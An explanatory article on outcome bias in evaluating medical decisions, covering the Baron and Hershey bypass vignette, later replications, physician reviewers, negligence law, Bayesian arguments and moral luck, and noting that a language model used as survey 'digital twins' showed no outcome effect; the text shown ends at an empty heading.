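# Outcome bias and medical decisions: why language models rate physicians' choices more favourably than people do

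## What is outcome bias, and how is it measured?

In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) had a language model answer in place of 2,058 real survey respondents. The respondents rated a physician's decision to operate more favourably when the patient recovered than when the patient died. The model's ratings did not differ significantly between the two outcomes, and they were much more favourable than the respondents' ratings.

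The respondents showed outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when the result reveals nothing new about how good the decision was. A court or hospital committee may blame a surgeon for taking a sensible risk because the patient died, or praise a surgeon for taking a foolish one because the patient survived. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) opens with a passage from the French philosopher Antoine Arnauld, who in 1662 called this way of judging "a fault condemned but seldom avoided".

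In 1966, the psychologist Elaine Walster found that people held a driver more responsible for an accident when the damage was worse. But "responsible" can refer to how much punishment someone deserves, and there may be good reasons to punish worse harm more heavily. To study how people judge the decision alone, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey, of the University of Pennsylvania, later asked people to rate the quality of the thinking behind it and gave them the odds in advance.

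### The bypass operation

Baron and Hershey used vignettes, short written cases that participants read and judge. The first case concerns a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. Chest pain has made him give up work he enjoyed, and it interferes with his travel and recreation. A type of bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of the people who have the operation die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The case has two versions, which are identical except that the operation succeeds in one and fails in the other, killing the man. They chose the 8% figure after pilot tests because it made the decision look difficult.

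Participants rated the physician's decision on a seven-point scale, and could use numbers in between:

| Rating | Wording |
|---|---|
| −3 | incorrect and inexcusable |
| −2 | incorrect, all things considered |
| −1 | incorrect, but not unreasonable |
| 0 | the decision and its opposite are equally good |
| 1 | correct, but the opposite would be reasonable too |
| 2 | correct, all things considered |
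| 3 | clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable |

This scale mixes whether the physician chose rightly with whether a reasonable physician could have chosen otherwise. Someone who thinks the operation was plainly the right choice, but would not condemn a colleague for advising against it, has no reason to give a rating above 2.

In Experiment 1, twenty undergraduates each rated 15 medical decisions. These included the heart case, a version of it in which the patient made the choice, a parallel set about a liver ailment, and several cases about diagnostic tests. In seven pairs, the two cases differed only in their outcome. Baron and Hershey placed the two cases in each pair as far apart in the questionnaire as they could, and gave half the students the cases in reverse order.

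Students rated the physician's decision to do the heart operation 0.85 on average when it succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died. On the scale, the first score is close to "correct, but the opposite would be reasonable too" and the second is close to "equally good". Even after the death, then, the students did not on average think the decision wrong. The mean difference across all seven pairs was 0.70 points. It was 1.23 in a case about choosing between two tests, 0.25 when the heart patient chose for himself, and absent when a physician had ordered a worthless test. In the surgical cases, the result affected ratings more when a physician had decided (a difference of about 0.8) than when the patient had (about 0.5).

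Twenty students each rated seven pairs, giving 140 comparisons. The successful version got the higher rating in 44.3% of them, the failed version in 9.3%, and the two tied in 46.4%. These percentages are shares of comparisons, although *Individual Differences, Expertise and Outcome Bias in Medical Decision Making* (Liaw, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) describes the 44.3% as almost half of participants. The paper does not report how many of the twenty students favoured successes overall.

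Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students afterwards whether they ought to have taken the result into account. Seven said no and one was unsure. The seven who said no had still rated successes higher, by a statistically significant margin (one that chance alone would rarely produce). Four of the eight believed that they had ignored the results, but all four had rated successes higher on average, by between 0.29 and 1.43 points. Eight people is a very small sample, but the answers suggest that these students understood the question and failed to follow their own standard.

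The students may still have suspected that the physician knew something they did not, or taken the death as a sign of clumsy surgery. Experiment 4 tried to rule out both possibilities through its instructions. Baron and Hershey told 29 new participants that the physician never performed the procedure and had no relevant information beyond what was on the page. They then analysed the decision ratings only of people who said that results should not count. The gap shrank but did not disappear, at 2.90 points on a scale that now ran from −30 to 30. In Experiment 3, which used the same scale, the decisions were gambles for money settled by a fair roulette wheel, so there was no hidden skill to infer. The gap there was 9.91 points, which shows that the effect does not depend on anything peculiar to medicine.

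### Outcome effect and favourability

Baron and Hershey defined outcome bias as the mean rating of the cases that ended well minus the mean rating of the matched cases that ended badly. They could call that difference a bias because they had told the participants everything the physician knew. Where a judge knows less than the physician did, a death can be real evidence that the physician chose badly, and the same subtraction may then pick up a sensible inference. So it is useful to have a neutral name for the subtraction itself:

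outcome effect = mean rating after success − mean rating after failure

An outcome effect is an outcome bias only when it is an error. The same two means also give a separate quantity, which is how well the judge thinks of the decision in general:

favourability = (mean rating after success + mean rating after failure) ÷ 2

For the physician in the heart case, the students' outcome effect was 0.90 and their favourability was 0.40, slightly above the neutral point. One would expect favourability to be near neutral, because Baron and Hershey chose the risk of death to make the decision look hard.

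The five judges in the next table are invented, and so are all their ratings.

| Invented judge | After success | After death | Outcome effect | Favourability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh, not swayed | −2 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Neutral, not swayed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Generous, not swayed | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Neutral, swayed | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Generous, swayed | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |

Three of these judges ignore whether the patient lived, yet they disagree completely about the physician. An outcome effect of zero therefore doesn't show whether a judge is right about the operation. A high opinion of the physician isn't a sign of outcome bias either, since a judge can hold the same opinion in both versions of the case.

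A judge's favourability limits the size of the outcome effect, because ratings can't go above 3 or below −3. A judge with a favourability of 2.5 can show an outcome effect of at most 1, by giving 3 after success and 2 after death, while a judge with a favourability of 0 can show an effect of up to 6. In general, the largest possible effect is twice the distance from the judge's favourability to the nearer end of the scale. Very generous judges may therefore look even-handed partly because the scale prevents them from showing a larger effect, which matters when comparing a group that rates near the top with one that rates near the middle.

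The outcome effect also can't show whether success raised the ratings or death lowered them. Finding out would require another group of participants who never learn the result. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) point out in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* that neither the 1988 experiment nor their replication of it had such a group.

### Hindsight bias

People often confuse outcome bias with hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable a result was after learning it. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975 by telling participants how a situation had ended, then asking what probability people who did not know the ending would have given to it. The participants' estimates were higher than the probabilities that such people actually gave.

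Hindsight bias is an error about how likely something was, while outcome bias is an error about how well someone decided. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) tested 191 Dutch doctors for outcome bias by asking them to rate the care a patient had received, and for hindsight bias by asking how likely a bad result had been. For a patient with abdominal pain, doctors who weren't told the result put that likelihood at 14.9% on average, compared with 20.0% for those who read that the patient did well and 32.4% for those who read that the patient did badly.

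Liaw and colleagues describe how one error can lead to the other. A judge who has seen the bad result may conclude that the physician should have seen it coming, and therefore decided badly. Baron and Hershey wanted to measure the result's direct influence on the rating, separate from any influence through the reader's estimate of the risk, so they included the 8% figure in the vignette. A reader who accepts that figure has no reason to revise the risk upwards when the patient dies. Baron and Hershey allowed that some participants might have disbelieved what they were told about the physician's knowledge, but they counted that as a bias too, so long as the reader had no good reason for the disbelief.

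### Comparing studies

Experiment 1 had a within-subjects design, in which each participant sees all versions of a case. This makes small effects easier to detect, because each person serves as their own comparison, but it also encourages participants to answer consistently. Many of the students said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. In a between-subjects design, each participant sees only one version, and the researcher compares the group averages. The outcome effect can then be measured only between groups, not for a single participant, and random assignment has to ensure that the groups are otherwise alike. Aiyer and colleagues switched to this design for their replication and found a larger effect.

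Baron and Hershey had tried a between-subjects design themselves in Experiment 5, with 111 students from a class that Baron taught. The students read about a classmate who chose decks of cards on behalf of them both, with a red card winning each of them $20. In one condition, the classmate first drew from a deck of unknown composition and then switched to an ordinary deck, half red and half black. A losing first card is some evidence that the unknown deck is a poor one, so switching was a better decision after a loss than after a win. Yet of the 29 students who read that the classmate won both times, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and 1 became less willing. Of the 29 who read that the classmate lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

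To compare studies that use different scales, researchers often use Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings spread around their average. For the physician in the 1988 heart case, the difference is 0.90 and the standard deviation is about 1.7, so *d* is 0.53. This estimate is very imprecise because it comes from only twenty students. Aiyer and colleagues put its 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, at 0.06 to 0.99. Similarly, "no significant difference" means that the data are compatible with no effect, but there may still be a small one.

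### Language models as respondents

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text will continue. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which uses example answers and ratings of the model's own answers. Post-training shapes how the model replies, including its tone and what it will approve or criticise.

In this research, a digital twin is a language model given one real person's survey answers and told to reply as that person would. For their main analyses, Toubia and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. They gave it, as plain text, each respondent's answers to questions about background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences, but withheld the respondent's rating of the physician, which the model had to predict.

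## How strongly do results sway people, including doctors who review other doctors?

### The large replication

Twenty students are too few to show how large the effect is, so Aiyer and colleagues repeated the heart case online with 692 adults. Each person read one of four versions, in which either the physician or the patient chose the operation and it either succeeded or failed. Participants first had to answer four questions about the case correctly, including what percentage of patients die from the operation. They then rated the decision on the 1988 scale, which runs from −3 to 3.

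| Who decided | After success | After failure | Outcome effect | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.77 |

Physicians and patients got nearly the same ratings after a success, but people marked physicians down further when the operation failed, so the effect is larger for physicians. One reason may be that some readers objected to the physician deciding, since the vignette never mentions the patient's consent. Participants raised ethical concerns in 45 of the 352 explanations they wrote about a physician's decision, but in only 3 of the 353 about a patient's. Even these concerns depended partly on the result, since 29 of the 45 came from people who read that the operation had failed.

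In the 1988 experiment, *d* was 0.53 for the physician and 0.21 for the patient, so the effect seems to have doubled for the physician and more than tripled for the patient. Part of the increase may come from how *d* is calculated, because no method for two ratings from the same people is quite equivalent to the method for separate groups. The gaps in scale points avoid this problem, and they grew too, from 0.90 to 1.36 for the physician and from 0.25 to 0.86 for the patient. But the new participants saw only one version, so they could not repeat an earlier answer as many of the 1988 students had. The 1988 estimates were also very rough. The 95% confidence interval for the patient's *d* ran from −0.23 to 0.66. The replication is therefore strong evidence that the effect exists in this case, but much weaker evidence about why it came out larger.

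Aiyer and colleagues also asked participants whether the outcome should count, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). The 44 people who answered 1 or 2 still gave higher ratings after success (1.71 on average) than after failure (0.96), a *d* of 0.64. This agrees with what Baron and Hershey saw in a handful of students, but the 44 people were only about 6% of the sample. The average answer was above 4 in all four conditions, so most people in the replication were not breaking a rule that they accepted. Nearly all of the few students whom Baron and Hershey asked had said no, but they had just rated the same decisions with both endings, which makes the point of the question easier to see. Some of the online participants may also have taken "outcome" to include the benefits that the physician could expect beforehand.

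No group rated the physician without knowing the result, so we can't tell how much of the 1.36-point gap is credit for success and how much is blame for failure. Ratings varied much more after failure (a standard deviation of 1.55) than after success (0.84), perhaps because some people marked the physician down sharply after a failure while others hardly reacted. Ratings after success may also have varied less because they couldn't go above the top of the scale.

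### Approval after the patient's death

Average ratings in the replication stayed above zero, on the side of "correct", even when the operation failed. Vives, Aparici and Costa (2018), in *The limits of the foreign language effect on decision-making*, found stronger approval among university students in Barcelona. Their version of the heart case states outright that the man recovered or died. Students rated the doctor's decision from 1 ("very bad") to 7 ("excellent"), with 4 as the midpoint. In one experiment 176 students rated both versions, and in another 684 students rated one version each. About half of them read the case in Spanish, their native language, and the rest in English, which most had learned in class.

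| Design and language | Patient recovered | Patient died | Outcome effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions, Spanish | 5.66 | 5.29 | 0.37 |
| Both versions, English | 5.61 | 5.13 | 0.48 |
| One version, Spanish | 5.54 | 5.12 | 0.42 |
| One version, English | 5.44 | 4.90 | 0.54 |

All four averages after a death are at least 0.9 points above the midpoint. The students rated the decision lower when the man died, but they still thought it was a good one. A judge who approves of the physician after a death therefore agrees with most groups of people who have rated this case. That approval needs explaining only if it is much stronger than theirs.

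The outcome effects in Barcelona were also much smaller than in the online replication. Among students who saw one version, *d*, calculated from the means and standard deviations, was about 0.4 in Spanish and 0.5 in English, less than half of the 1.10 that Aiyer and colleagues found for the physician. One reason may be the wording of the scales. On the 1988 scale, participants rate whether a choice was excusable and whether the alternative would have been reasonable, while on the Barcelona scale they rate only how good the decision was. The change of design made little difference in this sample. The gap in Spanish was 0.37 when students saw both versions and 0.42 when they saw one, which casts some doubt on the idea that switching designs explains most of the growth in the effect between 1988 and 2023.

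### Doctors reviewing doctors

Doctors know more than students about what good care looks like, so they might need to rely less on the result. But a doctor reviewing a real case rarely has a figure like the 8% in the vignette, so some of the outcome's effect on reviewers may be reasonable.

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, took 21 cases in which a patient had been harmed under anaesthesia and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They asked 112 practising anaesthetists, who did not know the study's purpose, to rate the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28 points. The effect was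 significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

Every patient in these cases was injured, so the comparison was between a bad result and a worse one. The anaesthetists' ratings might have differed more between a full recovery and a death. But a 31-point fall in "appropriate" ratings doesn't necessarily mean that an extra 31% of reviewers found fault, because some may have switched to "impossible to judge".

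A later experiment included the no-result group that the heart studies lacked. In *The presence of outcome bias in emergency physician retrospective judgments*, Gupta and colleagues (2011) had 587 emergency physicians rate six cases in which the care ranged from poor to excellent. Some physicians learned no results, and the others learned a mixture of good and bad ones. When the care was of middling quality, the result moved the rating by about one step on a five-step scale, for example from "good" to "average". It had less influence when the care was clearly good or clearly bad. Good results raised ratings by more than bad results lowered them, which suggests that reviewers overlook mistakes in cases that end well, in addition to judging cases that end badly harshly.

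Plaum and colleagues gave Dutch doctors four of the same cases, translated and adapted to local guidelines. In the headache case, which describes excellent care, the patient's outcome made no significant difference to the doctors' judgments. The table shows the percentage of doctors who called the care adequate in the other three cases.

| Case and intended quality of care | Good result | No result | Bad result |
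|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain, good care | 88% | 84% | 44% |
| Trauma, below-average care | 43% | 31% | 9% |
| Chest pain, poor care | 24% | 8% | 5% |

In the abdominal pain case, nearly all of the change came from the bad result, which cut approval by 40 percentage points. In the chest pain case, most of it came from the good result, which raised approval from 8% to 24%. One likely reason is that approval had little room to rise in the first case and little room to fall in the second. The larger effect of good results that Gupta and colleagues reported is therefore not a general rule, although the Dutch figures come from a yes-or-no question and the two studies used different scales.

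The same pattern appears outside medicine. In *Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental Decision-Making Context* (Damnjanović, Ilić and colleagues, 2019), 46 parents rated other parents who had ignored advice about their child, on a scale from 1 to 7. Participants rated a decision about recreational sport 5.20 when it ended well and 2.85 when it ended badly. For a decision about vaccination, the ratings were 1.76 and 1.26. Participants disapproved so strongly of the vaccination decision that a bad result could hardly lower their opinion further.

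Supervisors of trainee doctors judge reasoning as part of their job. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* (van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025), 62 supervisors in Rotterdam marked trainees' reasoning in six invented cases, three of which ended well and three badly. In one case, the trainee assumes that a breathless patient has pneumonia and prescribes antibiotics without considering a blood clot in the lung. The patient either recovers or turns out to have a clot. For the same reasoning, trainees averaged 6.26 out of 10 when the patients recovered and 5.25 when they came to harm. The pass mark in the Netherlands is 6, so a bad outcome lowered the average from a pass to a fail.

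In their written comments, the supervisors made an average of 2.35 negative points after harm and 1.80 after a recovery, while the number of positive points hardly changed. About 97% of all the points concerned the trainee's reasoning and very few concerned the result, so a trainee reading this feedback would have had little reason to suspect that the result had influenced it. *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?* (Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues, 2016) reported a similar effect. Physicians who were asked to look for biases in a colleague's handling of a case identified twice as many errors if the diagnosis had turned out wrong. In the Rotterdam cases, though, the trainee had overlooked an alternative diagnosis in both versions, so the lower mark may have been fairer and the supervisors too lenient when the patient recovered.

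It is unclear whether experience protects doctors from the effect. Liaw and colleagues tested 181 American doctors and medical students. On the medical questions, 86 gave higher ratings after good results, 52 showed no difference and 43 gave lower ratings after good results. Senior doctors scored lower for outcome bias than students, but the difference was statistically significant only on separate questions about coin-flip bets. The medical questions are also a poor test because they compared different operations on different patients. A doctor could rate a successful pacemaker operation above an abdominal operation with complications for purely medical reasons. Plaum and colleagues found no effect of years of experience, and note that Gupta and colleagues found none either.

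### Negligence

In a negligence case, a court has to decide whether someone took reasonable care, given what they could have known beforehand. American courts often describe this with a formula from the judge Learned Hand. A defendant is liable for leaving out a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the injury and L is the size of the loss. If a precaution costs a tenth of the possible loss, for example, leaving it out is negligent only when the chance of injury is above 10%. The formula uses the probability as it stood before the accident, but a jury always meets the case afterwards.

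In Kamin and Rachlinski's *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), 76 Stanford undergraduates listened to half an hour of recorded testimony about whether the city of Duluth should pay a drawbridge operator to watch for floods in winter. One group heard it as a planning hearing before the bridge's first winter. The others heard nearly the same evidence as a trial, after the city had gone without an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. Both groups had to apply a probability threshold taken from Hand's formula. In the planning group, 24% wanted to hire the operator, according to Stetson University's *When A Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023). A majority of the trial group found the city negligent for not hiring one, and the trial group also gave higher estimates of the chance of a flood.

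In a third group, the judge warned the students about hindsight and told them to consider other ways that events could have turned out. The warning made no significant difference. No group was told that the winter passed safely, so the experiment compares a bad result with no result. The setting also changed from a hearing to a trial, and people may apply a probability threshold differently when an injured party is asking for money. Professional judges also seem susceptible to hindsight bias. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises a 2016 study by Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan, who found the bias in judges' assessments of negligence.

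Kneer and Skoczen, in *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*, measured several kinds of judgement separately. Their ten experiments, with 2,043 people, used one story about a speeding driver and another about a farmer whose workers live beside a river. The farmer decides that a flood is unlikely this year and spends the money for flood protection on the workers' kitchens. In one ending the river stays low, and in the other a sudden flood kills a worker and two children. When each participant read only one ending, the flood ending led to higher ratings of the farmer's negligence (*d* = 0.61), the blame she deserved (0.70) and, most of all, the punishment she deserved (1.18).

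When a separate group of 84 people read both endings side by side, the effect fell to 0.26 for negligence, 0.49 for blame and 0.63 for punishment. Most of this group gave the two farmers identical ratings for negligence and blame, while about half thought the unluckier farmer deserved more punishment. So the size of an outcome effect depends a good deal on what people are asked to judge, and a study of punishment doesn't measure how well people think someone decided.

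### Why results sway people

One explanation is that people who learn of a flood come to think it was always likely, so the farmer looks careless for ignoring the risk. Kneer and Skoczen's first experiment fits this account. Participants who read about the flood thought the farmer had had weaker grounds for expecting a dry year, and this difference statistically accounted for most of the increase in their ratings of negligence and blame. But this correlation doesn't show which judgment caused the other, so a later experiment fixed the probability by telling participants that an expert witness had put the chance of a flood that year at 5%.

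When the story included the expert's figure, the flood no longer had a significant effect on ratings of negligence. A small difference remained (*d* = 0.28), however, and a modest effect could easily go undetected in a sample of 169 people. The effect fell to 0.38 for blame and 0.63 for punishment. People's revised estimates of the flood's probability therefore seem to explain much of the effect on negligence, but only about half of the effect on blame and punishment.

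The doctors' ratings are consistent with this. In the study by Plaum and colleagues, a bad result raised the estimated risk and lowered ratings of the care in the abdominal pain, trauma and chest pain cases. It changed neither in the headache case.

Revised probabilities are a less convincing explanation for the bypass ratings. Like the expert's 5%, the 8% in the vignette gave participants a stated probability, and everyone in the replication had to report it correctly before giving a rating. The outcome effect for the physician was still large. Participants may have accepted 8% as an average but concluded from the failure that this patient had been a worse candidate for surgery. Aiyer and colleagues did not ask them how risky the operation had been for him.

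People may also infer carelessness directly from harm, without thinking about probabilities. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability*, a law review article, describes outcome bias this way, as a tendency to assume that people who cause accidents have been careless. The Rotterdam supervisors listed more faults after a bad result, which fits this explanation. However, they gave their marks before writing the comments, so they may have looked for faults to justify a low mark. Inferences about hidden knowledge or clumsy surgery are also unlikely to be the full explanation, since a small effect remained when Baron and Hershey gave instructions meant to rule them out.

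Aiyer and colleagues tested three other possible explanations by asking participants how much the outcome should count, how responsible the decision-maker was, and whether most people would have made the same choice. Only the last helped explain the effect. After reading that the operation had succeeded, people were slightly more likely to think that others would choose it, and this accounted for roughly 15% of the outcome effect. The analysis was exploratory, and because the question came after the rating, calling a decision poor may have led people to say that fewer others would make it.

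A result also seems to sway people less when they compare it with an alternative. In another of Kneer and Skoczen's experiments, some participants read both possible endings of the farm story before learning which one had happened. This reduced the result's effect on judgments of negligence from 0.60 to 0.12, and its effect on punishment from 1.22 to 0.44. Asking people to estimate the risk before they learned the result helped much less. Reading both endings may have succeeded where the judge's warning in the drawbridge trial failed because participants did not have to imagine the alternative themselves.

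Finally, a patient's death may upset people, and that may affect how they judge the doctor. Vives and colleagues tested this indirectly by having some students read the cases in English, a foreign language for them. Earlier research had found that some biases shrink when people read a problem in a foreign language, either because it stirs weaker emotions or because it makes them think more carefully. If either change reduced the influence of results, the students reading in English should have shown a smaller outcome effect. In both heart experiments their effect was slightly larger, but the difference between the languages was not significant.

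Vives and colleagues then tried a situation that involved participants more personally. They asked 159 students to imagine investing €5,000 with one of two brokers, and told them 20 minutes later that they had gained or lost €750. Students using Spanish rated their own decision 6.28 after a gain and 4.93 after a loss, while those using English rated it 6.36 and 3.92. Again, the foreign language did not reduce the effect. These results are evidence against emotion as the main cause, but only if reading in English dulled the students' feelings about the death or the loss. In the heart experiments, the researchers did not measure those feelings, and they assigned the language to whole classrooms, so differences between classes could have hidden a small reduction.

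## Is it a mistake to let the result count?

Most people in the online replication thought the outcome should count when they rated the physician's decision. Decision theorists generally disagree. Baron and Hershey quote one of them, Ward Edwards, who called a decision "a bet" and held that its quality depends on "the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome". When the physician chose the bypass operation, nobody could know whether this patient would be among the 8% who die. A colleague giving advice at that moment could have discussed the risk, the pain and the extra years of life, but not the result. Baron and Hershey conclude that the result has no direct bearing on how good the decision was.

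The philosopher David Enoch makes a similar point about a basketball coach, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004, revised 2025). With the game tied and seconds left, the coach has to decide who takes the last shot. Whether she chose well depends on the players' chances of scoring, and a miss by the best shooter doesn't change those chances. Enoch adds that judging people this way is also practical, because how well the coach used what she knew is a better guide to her future choices than whether one shot went in.

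The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that a result can sometimes justify a choice. His example is an artist who leaves his family to pursue his art and then succeeds. But the artist's success also shows that he already had the talent when he left. We learn nothing comparable about a physician's choice when a patient survives an operation with a known death rate of 8%.

### When a death is evidence

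The argument so far assumes that the judge knows everything the physician knew. This is rare outside experiments, and Baron and Hershey accept that the result can then be a clue to what the decision-maker knew. They discuss a 1981 study by Terence Mitchell and Laura Kalb, in which nurses read about a colleague who left a bed rail down. The nurses thought a fall had been more likely when they read that the patient had fallen out of bed. That may be hindsight bias, but the fall may also suggest that the patient was a restless sleeper, which the colleague could have noticed. In *Judgment by outcomes* (1992), Hershey and Baron argued that research in their own field had not established that judging by results is a bias.

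An invented example shows how much a result can reveal. Suppose that careful surgeons lose 8% of their patients in some operation and careless surgeons lose 20%, and that a particular surgeon is equally likely to be either. If 100 surgeons of each kind operate once, the expected results are:

| | Patient dies | Patient survives |
|---|---|---|
| 100 careful surgeons | 8 | 92 |
| 100 careless surgeons | 20 | 80 |
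| Share who are careless | 20 of 28 (71%) | 80 of 172 (47%) |

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer for a death:

P(careless, given a death) = (0.5 × 0.20) ÷ (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.08) ≈ 0.71

A death therefore raises the chance that the surgeon was careless from 50% to 71%, while a success lowers it only to 47%. The death is more informative because it is two and a half times as common among careless surgeons, whereas most patients survive with either kind. If a judge rates careful surgeons 2 and careless ones −2, the judge's average rating should be about 0.14 after a success and −0.86 after a death. So an unbiased judge would show an outcome effect of 1.0, slightly more than the students showed in the 1988 heart case.

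In a reply also called *Judgment by Outcomes*, Raanan Lipshitz (1995) objected that Hershey and Baron's reasoning was a probabilistic version of "affirming the consequent". The ordinary form of this fallacy is to argue that because carelessness leads to deaths and a patient has died, the surgeon must have been careless. The example doesn't depend on that fallacy, because a death only makes carelessness more likely. But the objection is a useful warning against concluding too much from a death. If only one surgeon in ten is careless, a death raises the chance of carelessness from 10% to about 22%, so the surgeon is still probably careful.

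If both kinds of surgeon lose 8% of their patients, the chance of carelessness stays at 50% whatever the result. Baron and Hershey's fourth experiment came close to this situation, because the stated odds applied to a whole hospital and the physician who made the decision never operated. In a pilot study without that last detail, some participants had mentioned surgical skill as a reason to consider the result. With the plain vignette in the online replication, readers can more easily take surgical skill into account. Even then, a clumsy operation would show that choosing to operate was a mistake only if the physician had reason to expect clumsiness.

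The philosopher Brian Hedden has defended hindsight on similar grounds. Even people who have weighed the evidence correctly can't be certain that they have, so a bad result is some reason to think that the original estimate of the risk was too low. *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias*, a reply to Hedden, argues that psychologists have often recognised this possibility and that ample evidence still supports both biases. Hedden's argument is strongest when people must work out the risk for themselves, as the Dutch doctors did with the patient who had abdominal pain.

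Yet those doctors' estimates don't look like sensible learning from evidence. If a bad result is a reason to raise an estimate of the risk, a good result must be a reason to lower it, which is why the 50% in the surgeon example lies between 47% and 71%. Doctors who read that the patient did badly gave a higher estimate than those who never learned the result, which might be reasonable. But doctors who read that the patient did well also gave a higher estimate, though this difference is small and may be due to chance.

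Courts face the same problem when they decide what a jury may hear. *Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that a bad result is useful evidence to the extent that it is more likely under one side's account of the facts than under the other's. In the surgeon example, carelessness makes a death 2.5 times as likely. American judges must also weigh the value of evidence against the danger that it will prejudice the jury, and a death might well sway jurors more than that ratio justifies.

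### Competence

A hospital may care less about one decision than about whether to trust the physician with the next patient. For that purpose, a result can be useful even when it is weak evidence about the decision, and a long record is much more useful than one case. Over 100 operations, the careful surgeon would lose 8 patients on average and the careless one 20.

In their fourth experiment, Baron and Hershey also asked participants to predict each physician's future competence as a decision-maker, as if patients would use the predictions to choose a doctor. The scale ran from 0 (the least competent physician in the United States) to 100 (the most competent). The 25 people in this analysis had all said that results should not affect the prediction, but they still rated physicians 3.41 points higher after good results. The more the result affected a participant's rating of the decision,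 the more it tended to affect their rating of competence (a correlation of 0.85).

Under this experiment's instructions, a single result could not show a physician's skill. Some people who thought results should count gave reasons that would make sense elsewhere, such as a doctor's intuition or experience. Others seemed to treat luck as a personal trait. One wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions".

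### Blame and moral luck

Two otherwise conscientious drivers forget to have their brakes checked. Both drivers' brakes fail, and one of them hits a child who happens to be in the road. Most people would be angrier with that driver, although only chance made the difference. Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams made cases like this famous in the 1970s under the name "moral luck". Such cases are puzzling because it also seems unfair to judge people for things outside their control, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Control Principle.

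Michael Zimmerman keeps the principle by separating what people are responsible for from how blameworthy they are. The driver who hit the child is responsible for more, but deserves no more blame than the other driver. Michael Moore rejects the principle as Nagel understood it. We resent people more when they succeed in causing harm, and we feel guiltier when we cause it. Moore thinks the best explanation for these feelings is that people who cause harm really are more blameworthy.

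Even if Moore is right about the brakes, it doesn't follow that the physician deserves more blame when the patient dies. Moore's drivers were both at fault before anything went wrong, but a physician who takes a reasonable risk for the patient's benefit is not at fault. A closer comparison is between two careful drivers, one of whom kills a dog that runs into the road. Few of us would blame that driver more than the other. Williams pointed out that a faultless driver who kills a child will feel, and should feel, an "agent-regret" that a bystander does not. A physician may likewise owe a bereaved family time and an explanation without having made a worse decision.

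Philosophers have usually assumed that ordinary people judge the lucky and the unlucky differently. Kneer and Machery (2019), in *No luck for moral luck*, tested this with a story about a mother who leaves her two-year-old son beside a full bath while she answers the phone. In one version she returns five minutes later to find he has drowned, and in the other he is still standing where she left him. In one group, 196 people each read only one version. In another, 95 people read both, with a different name for each mother.

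| Judgement | Outcome effect, one version (*d*) | Outcome effect, both versions (*d*) | Rated both mothers the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| Blame | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
| Permissibility | 0.26 (not significant) | 0.06 (not significant) | 96% |
| Punishment | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

People who could compare the mothers nearly always thought them equally blameworthy, but over a third gave them different ratings for punishment. The pattern was similar for a toymaker who uses paint without testing it for lead. Kneer and Machery also asked 320 people whether, in principle, two people who do exactly the same thing in the same frame of mind are equally to blame when chance alone makes one result very bad. In this group, 83% agreed that they are, and 64% agreed that they deserve equal punishment.

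Kneer and Machery attribute the effect of the result on blame, when people read only one version, to hindsight bias. In a further experiment with 566 people, those who read about the drowning put the chance of an accident at 59% on average, compared with 47% for those who read the other ending. They did not think the mother had known more about the danger, but they agreed more strongly that she should have known. Kneer and Machery compare the effect to stumbling over the sentence "The old man the boat", which seems ungrammatical until the reader notices that "man" is a verb.

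They also consider a more charitable reading, in which the drowning is evidence that leaving the boy was dangerous. The story gives no odds, so the experiment can't rule this out. In Kneer and Skoczen's farm story, stating a 5% chance of a flood removed most of the effect on negligence. That doesn't do much to rule it out either, because a sensible reader would also stop using the result to judge the risk once an expert had stated it. The side-by-side ratings are better evidence for a bias, because they suggest that most people reject the influence of the result once they can see it.

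Such findings can't settle whether results ought to affect blame, because most people might be wrong. *Cognitive biases and moral luck* argues that attempts to explain away our intuitions as biases have empirical problems, and that even if they succeeded, their philosophical significance would be unclear.

In the online replication, Aiyer and colleagues found that people held the physician more responsible after a success (5.88 on a seven-point scale) than after a failure (5.23). Participants seem to have understood responsibility partly as credit rather than only as blame. Walster's participants, by contrast, assigned more responsibility after worse accidents.

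### Punishment and liability

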